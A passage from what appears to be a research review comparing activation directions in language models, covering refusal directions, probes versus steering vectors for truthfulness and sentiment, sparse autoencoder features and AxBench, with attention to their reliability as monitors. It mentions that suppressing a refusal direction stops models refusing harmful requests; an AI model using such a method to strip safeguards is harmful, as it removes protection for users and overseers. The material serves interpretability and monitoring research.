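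How much a false positive matters depends on what happens when the gate fires. In DSAS or CLABS, it pushes one token's activation and slightly reduces fluency. In CAST, it makes the model likely to refuse a legitimate request. A classifier that sorts training samples for reward hacking would discard or mislabel good data. A monitor that sends each firing to a human reviewer would, at 9% precision, produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

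## Refusal: one direction or several

CAST makes a model refuse by adding one vector, and the best-known result on refusal suggests why one is enough. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identified a direction in the residual stream that strongly controls whether a chat model refuses. As summarised in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Hawasly and Boughorbel, 2026), amplifying this direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, and suppressing it stops them refusing harmful ones.

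This finding is about controlling refusals, so it is only weak evidence that the direction can detect them. A monitor would also have to recognise every kind of refusal. The 2024 work contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, but models also refuse because a question is incomplete, because nobody could know the answer, or because a harmless question contains an alarming word.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

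Hawasly and Boughorbel computed a difference-in-means direction for each of eleven categories, using Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Several categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four others cover requests that are incomplete, that have no determinate answer, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as a person. For most categories, they compared the mean activation over 32 prompts that a model should decline with the mean over 32 benign prompts, both taken at a chat-template token just before the reply.

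The table gives the cosine between each category's direction and each of two safety directions. One safety direction comes from the dataset WildGuardMix and the other from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should not simply comply with.

| Category (dataset) | Cosine with WildGuardMix safety | Cosine with CoCoNot safety |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes (SorryBench) | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Hate speech (SorryBench) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
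| Inappropriate topics (SorryBench) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Unqualified advice (SorryBench) | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No determinate answer (CoCoNot) | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Unsupported ability (CoCoNot) | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Treats the model as a person (CoCoNot) | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Incomplete (CoCoNot) | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The closest pair in the full set is hate speech and help with crimes, with a cosine of 0.92, or about 24 degrees. The furthest apart are over-refusal and incomplete requests, at −0.06, slightly more than a right angle. Sampling noise can't explain such gaps, because when Hawasly and Boughorbel recomputed a category's direction from fresh sets of 32 prompts, the results had average cosines of 0.97 or more with each other.

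The source of the prompts explains part of the pattern, however. CoCoNot and SorryBench contain no benign prompts, so the researchers borrowed them from WildGuardMix. Nine of the eleven directions therefore include differences in style between datasets. CoCoNot's safety direction has a cosine of 0.72 with CoCoNot's direction for unanswerable questions, but only 0.66 with the other safety direction in the table, which comes from WildGuardMix. Resampling prompts from the same datasets would not reveal this bias, because every sample would share it.

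The categories are also based on the dataset's labels for how a model should respond to a prompt, which may differ from how it did respond. The over-refusal category is especially doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, its "decline" examples are XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. That would make its direction another safety direction and explain why it is so close to the others.

### Steering along each direction

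The steering results look much simpler than the geometry. Hawasly and Boughorbel assembled 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the strongest setting on Gemma, each of the eleven directions made the model refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the benign ones. They conclude that the directions work as a single control knob, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses.

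The directions produced replies in clearly different styles. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for unsupported abilities made the model reply that it was a text-based AI with no body. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that the question made no sense, and the one for unqualified advice made it add that it was not a lawyer.

At the strongest setting, the model refuses nearly everything, so differences between the directions are hard to see. At 60% of that strength, the share of benign prompts refused ranged from 47% for the incomplete-request direction to 100% for several of the safety directions. Most of this gap seems to arise because the non-safety directions need more strength to have the same effect. Along every direction, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rise together as strength increases. The single knob is a fair description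 of that trade-off, though a developer could not swap one vector for another without adjusting the strength.

To explain the common effect, Hawasly and Boughorbel used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose firing rates rose most on refused prompts. At layer 20, 517 features appeared in all eleven lists. The lists contain only about 1,435 distinct features, so any two were bound to overlap heavily, but eleven random selections of 1,000 from those features would share only about 27. The overlap across all eleven categories therefore seems real, although using the same benign prompts for every category probably enlarges it.

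The core does not cleanly detect refusal. GPT-4 labelled the features based on the prompts that activated them most. It labelled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts, but described the same feature as requests to transcribe attached media on unsupported prompts.

### Why good levers can be poor detectors

A made-up example shows how two directions can control the same behaviour but give different measurements of it. Suppose an activation has three components: whether the model is about to refuse, whether the topic is harmful, and whether the request lacks information. Ordinary answered prompts are at (0, 0, 0), refused harmful prompts at (1, 1, 0) and refused incomplete prompts at (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the average for ordinary prompts from the average for each refused group gives a safety direction of (1, 1, 0) and an incompleteness direction of (1, 0, 1). Their cosine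 is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Hawasly and Boughorbel call typical.

| Prompt | Activation | Dot product with safety direction | Dot product with incompleteness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Incomplete, refused | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful, answered | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Incomplete, answered | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Adding either vector raises the refusal component by 1, so the two are equally good at producing refusals. As a detector, the safety direction gives the same score to an incomplete request that the model declined and a harmful one that it answered, so no threshold can flag the first without also flagging the second. The direction (1, 0, 0) would separate them, but finding it requires examples in which refusal varies while the topic stays the same.

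Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking the difference in mean activations. They adjusted a vector until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and suppressing it made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests while preserving its answers to harmless ones. On XSTest, at any given rate of wrongly refused benign prompts, their vectors made the model refuse more harmful prompts than the difference in means did. The difference in means evidently contains something not needed to control refusal.

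They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each region is a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}\setminus\{0\}$$

The edges $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and every direction in the cone controls refusal. Even the direction through the middle of the cone has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{N}$ with each edge, or 0.58 when *N* is 3. Moving the activations along one edge induces refusal but does not change their projection onto another edge at that layer, so a gate built on the second edge could miss it.

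Changing a model's activations along one direction can alter how strongly they align with a perpendicular direction in later layers, because those layers can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave alignment with the other unchanged across layers. They still find several refusal directions that pass this test.

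This is strong evidence that more than one direction can control refusal. It's weaker evidence about monitoring, because adding an optimised vector may produce refusals even if the model's ordinary refusals barely vary along it.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The usual contrast between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones varies both harmfulness and refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the reply.

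At each position they calculated which of two averages an activation *h* lay closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

When the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, the score at the end of the instruction mostly matched whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, the score followed the model's decision instead, so harmful requests that it answered tended to score as harmless. A monitor using the later token would therefore tend to miss the harmful requests that a model wrongly accepts.

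Zhao and colleagues took a difference in means at each position and called the results the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1. Both directions can produce refusals. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions at its best layer, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

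To tell the two directions apart, the researchers followed each harmless instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". This is good evidence that the vectors do different things, but the researchers did not apply them in quite the same way. They applied the harmfulness vector only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal vector to the whole input because it had little effect on those tokens alone.

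Hawasly and Boughorbel computed two refusal directions. For the first, the standard one, they subtracted activations on answered benign prompts from activations on refused harmful prompts. For the second, they held harmfulness fixed by using refused benign prompts instead of harmful ones. The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.10. They conclude that the standard direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a general refusal axis. The benign-refusal direction was also unstable, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between versions from two datasets. Mistaken refusals may have too many causes for one direction to represent them.

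Zhao and colleagues also compared directions from different types of harm. On Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, while the corresponding average for harmfulness directions was 0.6. The high similarity between refusal directions is consistent with the eleven distinct directions because every category here was harmful. Hawasly and Boughorbel likewise found cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 among SorryBench's four categories, and much lower ones when the reason for declining was unrelated to harm.

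The harmfulness measure is also unreliable as a fixed detector. Zhao and colleagues averaged *s*(*h*) over all layers at the instruction's last token and classified a request as harmful if the average was positive. This correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. For harmful requests that the models had answered, it was correct 94% of the time for Llama 2, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2.

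Performance fell further on a moderation dataset from OpenAI whose texts are mostly not clear instructions. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught between 20% and 53% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the new dataset to the harmful average raised this to between 83% and 96%. These figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't show how many harmless texts in the same style the updated detector would wrongly flag.

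### Declining for lack of knowledge

When small models can't answer a question correctly, they often either decline or confabulate, giving a fluent but wrong answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this with 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions and answered 402 wrongly. A linear probe on its activations just before the reply predicted whether it would decline or answer wrongly 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline using only features of the question. The margin was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, and too small to distinguish from noise on Llama 3.2 3B.

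On Qwen, the difference in means was a poor substitute for the probe. The two directions were 63 degrees apart, and Kazei found that the difference in means also reflected topics and dates. It probably picked up dates because all 147 refusals concerned events after the cutoff, while 156 of the 402 wrong answers concerned earlier events. Subtracting the averages therefore gives a direction that partly marks recent dates. A gate using it could fire on a question about a recent film even when the model was about to answer.

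Kazei also compared three steering directions: the probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature that promotes the opening word "As", and a vector optimised to produce refusal openings. They were between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Steering strongly enough along any one of them made nearly all the wrong answers begin like refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."), but only about a third of the replies ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations had the same result.

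The autoencoder feature works well for steering but poorly for detection. It needed only about half the probe's dose to control the opening word, and it was active on every refusal. But it was also active on 49% of the wrong answers, so a gate that fired whenever the feature was active would be right only 43% of the time on these questions. A separate feature related to apologies showed the opposite pattern. It was active on 97% of refusals, but pushing along its direction never produced an apology.

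The evidence so far does not show that refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety use different directions. Kazei treats them as different behaviours but does not test how much their directions overlap. The closest evidence is the table of refusal categories, where the direction for unanswerable questions has a cosine of 0.31 with one safety direction and 0.72 with the other. These values differ too much between datasets to settle the question.

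### One control, many forms

The two sides would be compatible if many internal reasons for refusing acted through one final mechanism. Arditi and colleagues would then have found that mechanism, and the later work would have found its inputs. Kazei's results fit this explanation well for one small model, since three quite different vectors, and even a forced opening, led to the same outcome. The shared core of features in Gemma also fits.

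Other results fit less well. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the harmfulness direction did not push the models towards "No" as the refusal direction did, which it would have done if it merely triggered refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that affect refusal without disturbing one another, which suggests that there is more than one route to refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing any one of the eleven directions left many refusals in place, and Hawasly and Boughorbel suggest that redundant paths survived.

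So "one control, many forms" is a reasonable summary of the effect of adding a refusal vector to the model's activations on an ordinary request. But that doesn't make the fixed direction a reliable monitor. Even if a single control governed every refusal, a difference in means would still include components for the examples' topic, harmfulness and dataset style, as in the three-component example above.

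### Selecting a direction

A difference in means exists for every layer and token position, so researchers must choose one. Arditi and colleagues chose partly by checking whether the model's first predicted word matched a list of typical refusal openings, such as "I" or "As". *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check gives false positives, because "I can do that!" also begins with "I", and false negatives, because a refusal can begin with "Here's why". In Kazei's steering experiment on Qwen, most replies that opened like refusals also went on to answer.

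COSMIC avoids the word list by comparing activations. It takes candidate directions from every layer and the last five template positions, whereas one earlier method considered only the final position. Adding the right direction should make activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful prompts, and suppressing it should do the reverse. COSMIC selects the candidate that best meets both conditions. Siu and colleagues report that the resulting directions steer about as well as those from earlier methods, and that the selection also works when a model's refusals have unusual wording.

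Widening the search to more positions would not by itself remove the false positives, because they come from the word list. COSMIC's score also does not distinguish harmfulness from refusal. It is based on the assumption that harmful prompts are the ones a model would refuse, so a direction that represented only harmfulness could score well. Taking candidates from the template tokens reduces this risk if Zhao and colleagues are right that refusal dominates there.

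### The base model's precursor

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked whether the refusal direction already exists in a base model, which has finished its initial training on text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Reblitz-Richardson used the same contrast between refused and answered requests to compute one direction in the base version of OLMo-3 7B and another in the finished assistant. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

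Noise does not explain the low cosine, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts had a reliability of 0.99 in both models. The cosine is still higher than chance would produce, since 95% of comparison directions with matched statistics had cosines below 0.070. Over 13 late checkpoints of the base model, the precursor settled into its final form while its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that training after the base stage largely builds the refusal direction from scratch.

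He contrasts 0.155 with 0.999 for a set of directions that represent moral content, but the 0.999 measures stability within the initial training. The fairer comparison is the moral directions' cosine between the base model and the assistant, which was 0.757, still far higher than 0.155.

The result implies that a base model's refusal direction may not be the same vector in its assistant version, at least for OLMo-3. This is consistent with base models refusing some requests. Hawasly and Boughorbel cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that base models already refuse fairly often and that refusal directions from assistant models also work in base models.

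With a cosine of 0.155, the old direction could still be a good or a poor detector, depending on how much scores vary along it. Suppose the average activations for refused and answered requests are 10 units apart in the assistant. They are then 1.55 units apart along the old direction. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is about 0.99. If the standard deviation is 5, the AUC is about 0.59. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the assistant's refusal direction is among those along which activations vary least, while the old direction, from the base model, is not. This makes the worse result more likely, but confirming it would require testing the old direction, without refitting it, on labelled requests.

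## Truthfulness and sentiment: different methods find different directions

Whether the base model's refusal direction still detects refusals depends partly on how much activations vary along it. This variation also helps determine which direction best detects a concept, but it matters much less for steering, so the best direction for detection can differ from the best one for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses for truthfulness and sentiment. They built a family of directions with one adjustable number, λ:

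$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu}{\lVert(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu\rVert}$$

Here Δμ is the difference in means and *I* is the identity matrix. $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. When λ is very large, $\Sigma_W$ has almost no effect and the formula gives the direction of the difference in means. As λ shrinks, the formula gives less weight to directions along which texts with the same label differ widely. If $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse, the formula approaches the Fisher discriminant, a classical linear classifier, as λ approaches zero. With fewer texts than dimensions, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, so λ must be positive. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

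A detector should give less weight to dimensions that vary widely among statements with the same label, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the averages for true and false statements differ by 2 units in each of two dimensions. Among statements with the same label, the standard deviation is 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the second, perhaps because the second also reflects the topic. Suppose the model's behaviour depends on the sum of the two dimensions.

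| Unit direction | Gap between averages | Standard deviation of scores | AUC | Effect of a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 2.92 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| Fisher discriminant (1.00, 0.06) | 2.12 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.06 |

The Fisher discriminant gives almost no weight to the second dimension. It loses a quarter of the gap between the averages but removes almost two thirds of the noise, so it is the better detector. This noise doesn't matter for steering, which adds the same vector to every activation however much the activations already varied. Leaving out a dimension that affects behaviour therefore only weakens the steering effect.

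### How far apart the best directions are

Sadeghi and Becker tested the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They computed each direction from activations at the last token of about half the texts and measured its AUC on the rest.

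To measure steering, they recorded how far each direction moved the model's preference towards true answers or positive words. To keep side effects equal, they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means.

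The separation held at nearly every layer. For each combination of layer, model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker took the range of directions that performed within one standard error of the best. The steering range extended further towards the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the difference in means did not steer the model. In 55 combinations, the two ranges did not overlap. The 60 combinations come from three models and two concepts, so they are not 60 independent results.

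The exact position of the best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. But detection used the first 120 words of each review, while steering used the first 24 words plus a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The detection and steering ranges remained separate in all six combinations.

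The Gemma results are the clearest reason for caution when building a gate from a difference in means. Gemma's difference in means had an AUC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, little better than guessing, but adding the same vector did steer the model. A developer who checked only the steering would not have known that the vector was a poor detector. The best direction in the family had an AUC of 0.97 or more at the same layer, so the concept was easy to read there.

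These AUCs come from held-out questions in the same dataset. Sadeghi and Becker did not test their truthfulness directions on other datasets, and they cite earlier work in which truthfulness probes trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

### Detecting with one vector and steering with another

A developer can use a probe to decide when to intervene and the difference in means to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, by steering models towards answering "I don't know". They meant to target uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently when asked several times. The table shows how much the models' abstention rate changed, in percentage points.

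| Model | Steer all: uncertain errors | Steer all: correct answers | Probe gate: uncertain errors | Probe gate: correct answers | Weaker steering of all, same loss of correct answers: uncertain errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.4 | 7.5 | 28.9 | 2.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen | 30.1 | 3.0 | 25.2 | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemma | 18.3 | 0.8 | 17.4 | 0.6 | 15.0 |

For the same loss of correct answers, the gate always caught more errors than steering every question more weakly. The improvement was large only in Qwen, and Gemma lost just four or five correct answers. A gate that used the model's uncertainty about its first answer token, without reading activations, did about as well overall.

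This gate makes one decision per question, at the last token of the prompt. In a separate test, Sadeghi and Becker used directions computed at the last token to score every token of an answer or review, and kept the highest score. The AUC fell in all six combinations, by 0.05 to 0.10 for truthfulness and 0.04 to 0.08 for sentiment. Part of the loss may come from taking the maximum, which tends to give longer texts higher scores. They did not test directions computed from all tokens, which might have done better.

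### Carrying directions to unrelated models

Llama, Qwen and Gemma have activations with different coordinates and widths, so a vector from one model can't be used directly in another. Sadeghi and Becker ran all three models on the same 12,800 neutral texts and fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models, $h_B \approx M_{A\to B}h_A + b_{A\to B}$, without using truthfulness or sentiment labels.

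As the change of coordinates described by Yao and colleagues implies, a steering vector and a probe need different conversions. A steering vector is a change in activation, so the map carries it forward as $M_{A\to B}\,v_A$. To use model A's probe on model B, one first translates B's activation into A's coordinates and then takes the usual dot product:

$$w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}h_B+b_{B\to A}) = (M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A)\cdot h_B + w_A\cdot b_{B\to A}$$

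The carried probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.96 and the carried probe keeps 85% of the margin over 0.5, the carried probe's AUC is 0.89, and the share of wrongly ranked pairs rises from 4% to 11%. Carried probes kept only 65% to 79% of the distance between the two groups of scores, measured in standard deviations.

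Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect, less than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 transfers (9 of 12 on the standard-deviation scale). Some of the loss probably comes from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text. The loss was much larger when Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma using the conversion meant for steering vectors. Those probes kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUC, and one ranked examples slightly worse than chance.

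These results concern only ranking. A developer who also kept A's threshold would have to include the constant last term of the equation. The maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variation on the concept texts, so carried scores may spread over a narrower range than the originals, and the developer would need to check the threshold on labelled text from the new model.

Cosine similarity poorly predicted whether a carried vector would work. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-in-means vector, but they steered 72% and 70% as strongly as that vector did. Sadeghi and Becker argue that this happens because most of the length of Gemma's vector lies along directions that do not carry the concept, and the carried vectors point away from those directions but towards the part that does carry it.

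### Different vectors with the same steering effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that any steering vector could contain a part that does nothing. They approximate the effect of adding a vector *v* with strength α by

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

where *o* is the list of scores the model gives to possible next tokens. *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how quickly each score changes as each dimension of the activation changes. If $Jv_0=0$, then $v_0$ is in the null space of *J*, and $J(v+v_0)=Jv$. To this approximation, steering with *v* and with *v* + $v_0$ gives the same output, so observing the output cannot tell anyone which vector is the "real" one.

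Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose the output depends only on the first dimension, so that *J* = (1, 0). The vectors *v* = (1, 0) and *v′* = (1, 2) then change the output equally, although their cosine is only 0.45. As detectors they behave very differently:

| Token | Activation | Projection onto *v* | Projection onto *v′* (scaled to length one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.89 |
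| Concept absent | (0, 3) | 0.00 | 2.68 |

*v* ranks the tokens correctly, while *v′* ranks them in reverse order. This is another reason not to take successful steering as evidence that a vector detects the concept well. Anyone who can read the activations can still choose between the two vectors as detectors by testing both on labelled text.

The approximation is first-order, so it treats the output as a straight-line function of the push. Suppose the output is $h_1+0.1h_2^2$. For an activation at (0, 0), the Jacobian is still (1, 0). A push of strength 0.1 has almost the same effect in both directions, changing the output by 0.100 along *v* and 0.104 along *v′*, but a push of strength 5 changes it by 5 and 15. The effect also depends on the starting activation. At (0, 5), the Jacobian is (1, 1), and even a tiny push along *v′* has three times the effect of one along *v*. Two vectors are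 therefore equivalent on all prompts only if their difference is in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt.

The formula also covers only the effect on the next token. The steered activation can influence later tokens through attention, so a direction with no effect on the next token could still affect a later one.

The size of the null space in a real model is unclear. A model has more possible tokens than activation dimensions, so its Jacobian may not have an exact null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 94% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 86% in Qwen2.5 3B. But they derive these figures from how activations vary over 200 prompts rather than from the Jacobian, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two agree. The percentages also don't match their counts of active dimensions, which would give about 99% and 93%.

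Venkatesh and Kurapath's steering experiments are more informative. For five traits, including truthfulness and sentiment, they compared steering along a difference in means with steering along the same vector plus a random perpendicular one. They scored the resulting texts with classifiers and reported Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, and values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. They also compared the difference in means with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The cosine between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but *d* never exceeded 0.27.

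Small differences like these would also appear if neither vector had much effect at the chosen strength, so they mean little unless we know how large each vector's own effect is. In another test, on the prompts used to compute the vectors, adding the perpendicular vector gave a *d* of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores. That isn't fully convincing, because noise widens the spread of the scores, and *d* is divided by that spread, so noise alone should make *d* smaller on average.

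They also checked the next-token scores. Adding a perpendicular vector changed these scores 47% to 73% as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. A vector in the null space would not have changed them at all. If a model were equally sensitive in every direction, the figure would be about 71%, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one. The perpendicular vectors evidently affected the output, but not the measured trait. This supports the claim that many different vectors can have similar effects on a trait, as with the several directions that control refusal, but it does not establish the stronger claim that most of the activation space is inert.

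### Sparse autoencoder features as candidate directions

If steering cannot single out a direction, perhaps a method that looks for structure in the activations themselves can. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features without being told what to look for, and some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a standard direction for each concept. For an activation *x*, the feature strengths *f* and the rebuilt activation $\hat x$ are

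$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets most feature strengths to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once. Each feature has an encoder vector for reading its strength and a decoder vector for adding it back into the reconstruction. So even in an autoencoder, the direction that detects a concept can differ from the one used to steer it.

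Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether these features are canonical units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be broken down further). They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model.

One obstacle is feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. A gate built on one of the narrow features would miss the rest of the concept.

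Features can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. This lowers the training penalty, but the dictionary then has no feature for blue alone. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

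To test whether a smaller autoencoder's features were complete, Leask and colleagues added individual features from a larger one. In GPT-2, features whose cosine similarity with every existing feature was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. More similar features tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the autoencoder then counted the same information twice.

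Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first to test whether features were atomic. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Text about another German scientist shares some of those parts, so it may score fairly high on a gate that uses the Einstein feature. The researchers conclude that dictionary size should suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

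*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes another way for a gate to miss cases, called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has features for "animal" and "dog". Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so the dictionary can learn to use fewer active features by building the animal direction into "dog" and switching "animal" off for dogs. The "animal" feature then looks accurate on cats and horses but fails on dogs. This error is systematic, and a test set without dogs would not reveal it.

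The result can also depend on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. A developer who retrains an autoencoder therefore can't assume that an old feature will reappear. The old feature may still be a good detector, which the developer can test on labelled text, but it shouldn't be treated as the standard direction.

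### AxBench: many detectors, similar accuracy

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder features with other methods on 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages containing each concept, and Gemma's ordinary replies to other instructions served as negative examples. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept.

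The evaluation also included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about riverbanks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. These examples test whether a direction responds to a word instead of the intended concept, a form of polysemanticity that matters for a gate.

The table shows average results for selected methods. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

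| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier using only word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main axis of variation in concept examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

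Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well the top three methods detect concepts. All three steer by adding a single vector, with the strength tuned separately for each concept, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The scores should have been similar if the methods had found the same direction. A concept can therefore have several directions that detect it about equally well.

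Comparing the two autoencoder rows helps separate poor features from poor descriptions. Choosing a feature by its published description gave an AUC of 0.695, while choosing the best feature on labelled examples gave 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from selecting the wrong feature for the concept. Wu and colleagues note that the automatically generated descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss broader ideas. With better selection, the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

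The difference in means did much better in AxBench than it did for Sadeghi and Becker on Gemma 3. The models differ, and so does the difficulty of the tasks. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 in AxBench, so a passage's vocabulary was usually enough to identify the concept. Vocabulary helps less in deciding whether an answer is true, because a true and a false answer to the same question can share most of their words. A high average in AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a difference in means will detect truthfulness or another behaviour that has no characteristic vocabulary.

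Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives, so only about 1% of passages contained the concept. The F1 score of the difference in means fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79, depending on the model and layer. For autoencoder features chosen by description, it fell from 0.70–0.78 to 0.24–0.32. Wu and colleagues chose thresholds to maximise F1, so a gate that kept a threshold tuned on balanced data would probably do worse.

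## Behaviour vectors tested across many prompts

Wu and colleagues tested each AxBench direction on text similar to its training examples. A developer who reuses a vector for a behaviour such as power-seeking also needs it to work when the questions, instructions and answer format change. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of such vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computing one for each of 40 datasets.

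### Forty behaviours in 2024

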